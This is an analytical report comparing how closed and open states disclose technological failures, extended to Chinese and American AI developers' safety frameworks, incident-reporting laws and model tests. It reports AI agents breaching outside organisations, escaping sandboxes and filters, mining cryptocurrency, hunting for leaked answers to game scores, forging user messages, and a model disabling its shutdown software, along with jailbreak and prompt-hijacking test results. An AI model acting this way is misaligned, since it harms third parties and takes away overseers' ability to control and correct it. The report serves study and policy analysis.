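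Concealed deaths are unlikely to explain Kahn's result, because if authoritarian governments undercount their dead, the true gap is larger than the measured one. But deaths in an earthquake depend on building standards, hospitals and rescue services, all of which can be poor even when a government hides nothing. A study of factory or laboratory accidents would be more relevant to AI, but it would be vulnerable to undercounting, since the government that ran the laboratory would often supply the count.

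### Failures in open states

Engineers in open states have also failed to pass on warnings. The foreword to the IAEA's study praises the United States for its thorough response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and says the Soviet Union ignored the lessons. But American engineers had missed an earlier chance to prevent the accident. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, wrote memos asking for clearer instructions. The instructions had not reached Pennsylvania by March 1979, when the same thing happened there and part of the core melted.

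Military secrecy made such failures harder to discover. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified documents and interviews to study near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. One occurred on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

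Sagan argued that the armed forces often learned little from such events because people feared blame, reported selectively and kept information from one another. Drexel and Kelley found much the same faults in China. American generals answered to an elected president, but for decades few voters or journalists knew enough to ask them about the alarm at Volk Field.

Commercial secrecy can have similar effects. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, for permission to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In October 2018 a MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a correction, there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft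 keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

The next day, China's regulator became the first in the world to ground the MAX. The FAA followed two days later, after most other countries. China risked less by grounding an American aircraft than the United States did, and it might have been slower to ground one of its own. Still, the closed state acted on a known danger sooner than the open one, whose regulator trusted a company it relied on for technical knowledge.

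At Fukushima, Japan's regulators were even closer to the company they supervised. In 2000 an inspector told the government that the plant's owner, Tepco, had concealed damage to a reactor. Officials gave his name to Tepco and took two years to make the matter public. In 2008 Tepco's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, far higher than it could withstand. The company gave the regulator this estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of about that size caused three reactors to melt down. An independent commission of the Japanese parliament later called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco.

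Elections and a free press did not prevent these failures, which closely resemble the one at Chernobyl. In each civilian case, the organisation that designed or ran the machine knew of a danger, and the people who depended on the machine did not. Money mattered more at Boeing and Tepco, and state prestige more in the Soviet Union. Regulators in all three countries lacked either the independence or the knowledge to contradict the experts.

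Open states did better after the accidents. A presidential commission published a detailed account of Three Mile Island, including the neglected memos, within seven months. Congress obtained Boeing's internal messages, and US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The table shows how long the public waited for a detailed explanation of each failure.

| Failure | Date | Detailed public account | Delay |
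|---|---|---|---|
| Volk Field alarm | 1962 | 1993 | 31 years |
| Sverdlovsk | 1979 | 1994 | 15 years |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | October 1979 | 7 months |
| Chernobyl's control rods | 1986 | 1991 | 5 years |
| Fukushima | March 2011 | July 2012 | 16 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | September 2020 | 23 months |

Six well-known cases are not a fair sample, and near-accidents that harm nobody attract less attention than disasters. But the longest delay was in a United States military programme, and the short delays were all in civilian industries in democracies, where the harm was obvious and outsiders could demand documents. A closed state can still correct a machine without publishing an explanation, as Soviet engineers did when they changed the remaining RBMK reactors, but outsiders lose the chance to check the explanation and other organisations lose the chance to learn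 from it.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Private companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI in both China and the United States, so an AI developer is in much the same position as Boeing or Tepco. The 737 MAX and Fukushima accidents suggest that democracy by itself will not protect the public from a company that hides a fault. The political system matters more once someone outside the company suspects a problem, because an American court or congressional committee can demand the company's files and a newspaper can print them.

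However, AI accidents may be harder for outsiders to notice. Crashes leave wreckage and reactor accidents leave fallout, but when a model gives bad advice to thousands of people, there may be no sign that the resulting harms share a cause. Outsiders can partly make up for this by testing models themselves. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can examine them without the Chinese government's permission. These tests provide an independent check on AI, as satellite images of night lights do on economic statistics, but they cannot reveal what happened inside a laboratory before release.

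The pace of AI development also reduces the value of a slow, thorough inquiry. Soviet designers had more than ten years between the Leningrad accident and Chernobyl, and RBMK reactors stayed in service for decades, but developers replace AI models within months. An investigation as long as the one into the 737 MAX might describe a model that nobody uses anymore, though its lessons about testing could still apply to the next model.

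A regulator that judged AI developers by how many incidents they disclosed would give them the same reason to adjust the count that death ceilings gave Chinese officials, in a democracy as much as in a one-party state. It would do better to punish concealment and look for evidence from users and independent testers.

The open states' advantage is least certain in military AI. If an American company's model misread a radar signal on a classified network and an officer corrected the error in time, secrecy could keep Americans waiting as long for an explanation as they did after the bear incident.

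## How Chinese and American AI developers manage risk and report failures

Commercial AI developers in China and the United States have had serious failures and have publicly described some of them. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Chinese engineers have described agents that evaded controls while being trained on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's systems. These cases are a more direct test than reactor accidents or epidemics of the claim that closed states hide failures. Developers' routine precautions also matter, because a company that never looks for failures is unlikely to find any to report.

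### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might promise to tighten its security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The fullest comparison of such promises is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, one of them from a Chinese university, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. This was still the latest edition listed on the institute's website in December 2026.

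| Company | Country | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | Yes |
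| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

The American companies score 1.78 on average and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. But Anthropic and xAI, which operate under the same government, are two points apart. Mistral scored below every Chinese company, although it is based in a democracy in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. A country's form of government can therefore explain only part of these differences. The three highest-scoring companies also have some of the most capable models and the most money to spend on safety staff.

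Published frameworks commit companies to little. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. Few of the frameworks set numerical limits. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and xAI has not said who has the authority to apply its limits.

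The Future of Life Institute also warns that its comparison may be unfair to Chinese companies. American developers often make voluntary promises, while Chinese ones mainly watch for regulations, including drafts. A Chinese company that breaks a binding rule can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, or lose its licence, which gives it a stronger incentive to comply than a voluntary promise would. This defence is fair where binding rules exist, but the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses the gravest risks from advanced models, such as help with weapons or loss of control. The three Chinese companies in the index have signed general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic, but none has published a detailed plan of its own for these risks.

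The gap has not been closing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found a clear divide between the top three companies and the rest. Over the next six months, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades fell, but so did OpenAI's and xAI's.

### What Chinese institutions ask of developers

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, asks developers to test regularly for loss of control. It proposes a database of AI vulnerabilities and a system through which developers, service providers and technical institutes would share information about threats and incidents. Engineers at one company could then learn from failures at another, which Drexel and Kelley thought Chinese secrecy prevented. But the framework is guidance, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

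A draft standard from Shanghai requires developers to evaluate fewer risks than it identifies. It lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the abilities that might make a model dangerous, but the clause on what developers must evaluate covers only help with cyberattacks.

Some Chinese experts take the larger dangers seriously but don't consider them urgent. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The report acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Many Western experts would have made the same judgement about timing a few years earlier, and it may have nothing to do with censorship.

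The Carnegie Endowment has traced the rise of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes and gives worried scientists a platform. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reports that the association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Neither the plenary nor Xi's attendance required developers to open their files to inspectors.

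Chinese officials have been most active on AI agents and fairly open about that work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cybersecurity emergency team warned the public in March 2026 about OpenClaw, the agent that Beijing reportedly curbed in government offices. Instructions hidden in a web page could trick the program into leaking its user's data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later report, linked to the country's cybersecurity standards committee, that proposed eight new standards for agents, six of them within one or two years.

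The Chinese government evidently does not censor every discussion of faulty AI. Its security ministry has told millions of people how OpenClaw, a popular program, can harm them, much as a good regulator would. But OpenClaw began as an open-source project outside China, so no Chinese official or national champion had to admit a mistake. The political scientists' findings on Chinese complaints suggest that people are most likely to withhold bad news when it reflects badly on them.

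The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more critical, arguing that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, though it also quotes Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. Both can be true, because developers may agree about which precautions are sensible but differ in what they can say when one fails.

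### Testing before release

When American developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, describes a test with three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, which 12 scientists with doctorates also answered for comparison. All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index described tests of whether their flagship models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The institute found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral's Large 3, and no details of any for Z.ai's GLM-5.

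A company may run a test without disclosing it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs its own safety assessments, and ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, reports that the academy invited companies to register for a first round in 2026. Chinese regulators also test every public chatbot before release, mostly with questions about politics. But outsiders have no published results to check or dispute.

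American reports have gaps too. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own staff's use of the model, and it said the outside tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. Almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations, and some paid the outside testers. None ran a trial to measure how much more a person could do with the help of its flagship model than without it.

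Outside testers in the West also depend on permission. In October 2026, Zvi noted in his weekly AI commentary, *AI #190*, that Britain's AI Security Institute had regained access, which implies that the institute had lost it. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November, Zvi described OpenAI's new arrangement in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded evaluators".

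The American government has relied less on developers' goodwill than its voluntary testing scheme suggests. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model. It had earlier restricted two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities, and the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend one of them within days of its release. Admirers of central control attribute such powers to Beijing. But American officials, like China's regulators, stepped in only after the developer had trained and used the model.

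### Legal duties to report an incident

In the United States, state laws require large developers to report some failures. The table compares the main rules as the *AI Safety Index* summarizes them. The European code applies only to companies that sign it.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
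| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| European Union code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| China's rules on generated content | Unlawful content and misuse by users | No fixed number of days |

The New York law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. A federal duty to report incidents to Congress was still a proposal after the November 2026 elections, though Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thought both parties might support one.

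California and New York define a critical safety incident narrowly. It must involve injury or death caused by a loss of control or by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. An agent could therefore break into a company's servers and steal its data without triggering a report.

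The Chinese rules, which date from 2023, would fail to cover the same event for a different reason. They treat an incident as unlawful content, such as a banned political statement or a faked video. The provider must remove the content, retrain the model if necessary, and tell the authorities. China's general cybersecurity law may require a report when a network is attacked, but the AI rules were not written to address misbehaving agents.

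Chinese AI developers' failure reports go to the government, not to the public. If companies file them as required, officials could know a good deal about failures that the press has never mentioned, so a lack of public disclosures does not show that the state is unaware of them.

### Protection for people who speak up

The Future of Life Institute found that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, including in AI safety. California, by contrast, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation.

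Company whistleblowing policies differ in the same direction. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs, and Google DeepMind and Meta had described theirs in part. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, although Alibaba's code of ethics forbids retaliation.

American companies look worse when judged by their actions. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her critical memoir, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 without a good explanation, according to the commentator Zvi, though his account is not an official finding. In China, an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Her post went viral and forced the company to act against the manager, but Alibaba dismissed her in 2021, saying that she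 had spread false information.

The institute found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Their staff may be content, have nothing to report, or be too afraid to complain. The institute found no such reports at Mistral either, which operates in a country with a free press, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that staff are afraid.

### What American companies disclosed in 2026

On 11 July 2026, AI agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, says that on 20 July, four days after the announcement, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

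METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated separately and published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking skills and believed the agents were isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

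In the earlier model of how organisations fix faults, OpenAI failed at the first step, which is noticing the problem. Its staff did not know about the attack during the week after it, so they had no bad news to hide. A free press, elections and whistleblower laws do nothing about a failure that nobody in the company has seen. They matter once the failure is known, and here the American system did fairly well. Outsiders could read a detailed account, including a report by people who did not work for OpenAI, within 44 days of the attack's end, compared with seven months for Three Mile Island.

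No law clearly required such an account. Earlier that year, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy of notifying any outside body. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so under California's definition the attack would probably have counted only as an attempt to deceive the developer. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were taking part in a test, and an opposing lawyer could have answered that the test was of hacking, not deception.

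Anthropic disclosed its own failures on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that two Claude models and an internal Anthropic model had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the first of them in April. One model had also released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The announcement came at least three months after the first of these evaluations, so Anthropic either monitored them poorly and noticed the breaches only in July, or noticed them earlier and was slow to tell the public. Anthropic made the announcement ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, when developers had good reason to search their logs for similar incidents.

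Other disclosures needed more outside pressure or took longer. Google confirmed an incident in September only after the press reported it. OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. Developers would be more reluctant to inform a government than almost any other victim, because a government can punish them, but OpenAI did eventually disclose the American incident publicly.

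OpenAI was much faster to report a failure later that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the open internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had published a report by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. It also paused other work with its most capable models. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August, so the summer's corrections had not prevented another escape.

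These companies disclosed a good deal, and they were under pressure to do so. Victims could identify an attack, journalists were asking questions, and competitors were making their own announcements. A failure confined to a developer's own servers would have created none of this pressure, and people outside the companies cannot tell how many such failures went unreported in the United States.

### What Chinese engineers disclosed

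Two accounts from China describe that kind of failure. The first is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper about ROME, a model that engineers trained on Alibaba's cloud to carry out programming tasks. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

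The engineers first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured server, but the violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs. When they compared the times of the alerts with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the firewall, and had diverted processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither helped with its tasks.

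The engineers described current models as "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". They then built training examples of tasks that could lead the model to do something unsafe, along with examples of how to finish those tasks safely. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers mention an Alibaba incident involving "agentic behaviors without permission", apparently this one, and credit the company with handling it properly.

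The second account comes from DeepSeek, which has no safety framework and received an F. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek's agents practise. Each agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment that should prevent it from affecting anything outside. DeepSeek's engineers found agents searching system files for leaked answers to their tasks and trying to forge messages from a user. After the engineers restricted access to those files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the storage system so badly that the system shut down.

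Other damage was accidental. One agent crashed the core of the operating system with a careless search, and another attacked its own environment instead of a practice target. Huang and colleagues distinguish these blunders from agents' attempts to find answers, and concede that their new controls would not prevent such crashes.

DeepSeek's and OpenAI's agents were apparently both looking for information that would let them score higher without doing the intended work. Developers in both China and the United States train agents by rewarding high scores, and an agent in either country may take a shortcut if it can find one. This supports the view that AI technology matters more than the form of government, at least for how failures begin.

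The two papers also count against the strongest version of the information claim, that fear silences Chinese engineers about every failure. Both were written in English for an international audience, and the second carries the name of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The engineers had also reported the problems fully within their companies, since teams had investigated them and built defences.

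But these failures were easy to admit because they embarrassed no official and, as far as the accounts show, hurt no outsider. The engineers could present each one as a difficulty they had partly overcome, in a paper meant to show off their work. The Alibaba account gives neither the date of the alerts nor the number of episodes, and neither paper mentions telling a regulator. A harder test would be whether a Chinese developer would admit that its agents had probed a ministry's network, as OpenAI admitted its agents had done to American government sites. Drexel and Kelley's argument implies that a developer would be much more likely to stay silent about that than about the failures that Alibaba's and DeepSeek's engineers described.

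### Why there may be fewer Chinese disclosures

American companies' failures in 2026 received far more public attention than Chinese companies' failures. Part of the difference may be that researchers who read only English miss notices in Chinese and may not think to look for an accident in the middle of a paper about data storage. If a complete search still found fewer Chinese disclosures, there would be at least four possible explanations.

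Chinese developers may be more careful and so have fewer incidents. Their agents may be less capable or do less work, and so have fewer opportunities to cause harm. The companies may also monitor their agents less closely and miss incidents, or notice incidents and not disclose them. The invented figures below extend the earlier formula for recorded accidents by separating noticing an incident from disclosing it.

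| | Incidents | Share noticed | Share of those disclosed | Public disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | 20 | 50% | 40% | 4 |
| More careful or less capable rival | 5 | 50% | 40% | 1 |
| Rival that monitors less | 20 | 12.5% | 40% | 1 |
| Rival that conceals more | 20 | 50% | 10% | 1 |

Each of the three rivals has made one public disclosure, so the count doesn't show which one monitors poorly, which conceals incidents and which has less capable models. The right response differs in each case. A rival that monitors poorly needs better tools, which other countries might share. A rival that conceals incidents needs protection for staff who report them, or pressure from outside. A rival whose models are merely less capable will have more incidents as those models improve.

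Tests can help show whether an agent stays in its sandbox because its developer was careful or because it lacks the skill to escape. If independent researchers gave Chinese and American agents the same tasks in the same sandbox, they could measure how often each tried to get out and whether it was able to. Many Chinese models are available for such tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, did not need a report from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, to find that the model could break out.

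Researchers would also need to know how much work the agents do. DeepSeek says a single unit of its system runs about three million sandboxes a day. If one run in a million went seriously wrong, that unit alone would have about three incidents daily. Huang and colleagues give no failure rate, so readers can't tell whether the failures they describe are rare or routine. The reports on Hugging Face describe one very bad event in detail but also omit how often smaller ones occur.

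Poor monitoring is harder to detect from outside. Alibaba's engineers learned of ROME's behaviour from a firewall, not from their training data, and OpenAI's staff took a week to discover the connection between its agents and Hugging Face. An inspector could test a developer's monitoring by planting harmless violations and counting how many the developer finds. If a company caught nine out of ten, its claim to have had few real violations would deserve some trust.

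The most useful evidence of whether a company conceals failures comes from failures that others discover independently. If victims and journalists uncover ten incidents involving a company's agents, and the company had already reported six of them, it probably discloses about 60% of such incidents. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The estimate covers only incidents that outsiders can see, and it works badly where journalists are too frightened to investigate. But a victim in another country can report an attack without the approval of Chinese censors, just as Swedish workers could measure the fallout from Chernobyl.

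No one has yet collected enough cases from either country to measure how openly its developers report failures. The available evidence shows that Chinese developers disclose some failures and that American developers do not disclose all of theirs. It is consistent with a smaller difference between the two countries, in which engineers in both discuss technical faults fairly freely, but Americans have more protection, and face more pressure, when a failure harms someone powerful.

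### Other authoritarian states

Almost no comparable information exists for authoritarian states other than China. The *AI Safety Index* grades no company from Russia or the United Arab Emirates. Two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and G42 later published a safety framework. A company under an authoritarian government can therefore make a public safety commitment and publish a framework. Mistral, in democratic France, made the same commitments but has not yet published one. The Emirates depend heavily on American chips and partners, which gives their companies a commercial reason to adopt American practices.

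Russia's main developers, Sber and Yandex, did not sign the Seoul commitments. Sber is a state-controlled bank under Western sanctions, so it has less to gain from reassuring foreign partners. Neither country has a documented failure like those at Alibaba and DeepSeek that would show how its engineers behave when an agent breaks the rules. For now, any conclusion about how authoritarian states report AI incidents applies only to China.

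## What tests of Chinese and American models show

If China's political system makes its AI less safe, outsiders may be able to detect this by testing the models. Testers have found some evidence that Chinese models obey dangerous requests more often than American ones and work less well on subjects that the Party dislikes. The cause is harder to establish, because Chinese and American models also differ in ways that have little to do with censorship or fear.

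### The American government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* lists the American models as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

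CAISI asked the models for harmful help, such as phishing emails or steps for making malware, and added a jailbreak, wording that gets a model to ignore its training to refuse. TechRepublic reports that with publicly known jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models complied in 5 to 12%. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* gives 94% for DeepSeek's models and 8% for the American ones.

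In a hijacking attack, someone other than the user hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, as in the warning about OpenClaw. NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

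CAISI is part of the US government, which wants customers to choose American AI. When it published the results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* noted that the evaluation described Chinese models as "adversary AI". These are good reasons to check CAISI's choice of tests and its wording. But it would be hard to get scores of 94% and 8% from two equally safe sets of models just through the choice of questions, and other researchers can download DeepSeek's models and test them.

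### A mixed result for a newer model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, was much less one-sided. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June. CAISI put it in a simulated workspace, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, CAISI used practice cases to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks, then ran that attack on new cases. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for stronger attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners.

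GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests for hacking help in which CAISI stated a malicious purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. Those tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and security researchers do such work to test defences, so complying with them is less alarming than helping a declared criminal. On sensitive biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer questions than other Chinese models but far more than the American ones.

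An article in Just Security proposed that the United States hold all models to one safety standard, whatever their origin, and predicted that no Chinese model would come close to passing. A common standard is a good idea, but the prediction is too sweeping, because CAISI reported a favourable result for GLM-5.2 on hijacking. Publishing that result also makes CAISI's unfavourable ones more credible. However, CAISI's hijacking and refusal tests are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly.

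The comparison has a larger flaw as a test of politics, because CAISI ran the American models with their developers' external safeguards switched on, including filters for dangerous subjects, and ran the Chinese models without any. This was fair for a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on its own servers, since those are the conditions it would face. But without the filters, Opus 4.8 might have answered some of the biology questions that GLM-5.2 answered.

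CAISI also tested only how easily someone could misuse a model through prompts. A person who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing altogether, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Good refusal scores therefore indicate much less protection in an open model than in a closed one.

### Tests from Beijing and from private companies

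A Chinese group has also published unflattering results about a Chinese model. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun AI took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

Fangcun found the new model safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several situations, including ones that gave it an incentive to use blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2%. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test,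 so it might behave differently in normal use.

Fangcun has no obvious reason to favour the American side, yet it found serious faults with DeepSeek. Its published results include no American model, so they don't show whether DeepSeek is worse than an American developer. The report is evidence that Chinese researchers can publicly criticise a leading Chinese company's safety, although Reuters considered the report unusual.

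The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August after a two-week delay for extra safety testing. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. It also reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which the testers had forbidden. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's agents had taken similar shortcuts, so this rule-breaking is hard to attribute to Chinese politics.

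### Politics in the answers

Chinese models differ politically from American ones. TechRepublic reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

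Censored text could produce such a difference even if a developer never told its model to avoid a subject. Eddie Yang, who later ran the test on Weibo posts, and the political scientist Margaret Roberts studied this in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two sets linked very different adjectives to ideas such as democracy and collective action, and the differences carried over into software that used the embeddings.

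Some of this difference may come from the contributors' own opinions, since different people write the two encyclopedias. Modern chatbots also learn from far more text than an encyclopedia contains, much of it foreign. American models learn from Chinese web pages too, yet they repeated Party claims much less often than DeepSeek did. This suggests DeepSeek's choice of data or later training also mattered, as one might expect when Chinese regulators test chatbots for "correct" political answers.

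When a model misinforms people about a protest, it is doing what its government wants, so the misinformation is closer to deliberate misuse than to an accident. Censorship would support Drexel and Kelley's concern about disasters only if it also made models worse at nonpolitical work.

### Forbidden words and faulty code

The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November 2026 that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a model might write good code in every standard test but worse code for a customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment that tested DeepSeek-R1 for this problem.

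CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave DeepSeek 50 coding tasks and varied the wording around them in 121 ways. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, and scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Some prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* reports that these words were not directly relevant to the task. It also reports that CrowdStrike first measured how often DeepSeek and comparable Western models wrote insecure code without them.

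Without political wording in the prompt, about 19% of DeepSeek's code had severe flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. Press reports said that political words raised the risk by "up to 50%", which could be mistaken for a rise of 50 percentage points. The Tibet increase was 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline.

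The Tibet figure is also one of the highest among the 121 wordings. Each wording had 250 tests, from fifty tasks run five times each. If the true rate were 19% for every wording, chance alone would probably push the highest result to about 25%. The Tibet figure is only slightly above that, and repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results, which makes extreme figures more likely. A consistent rise across many political phrases, but not across equally unusual phrases that censors don't care about, would be better evidence than any single figure.

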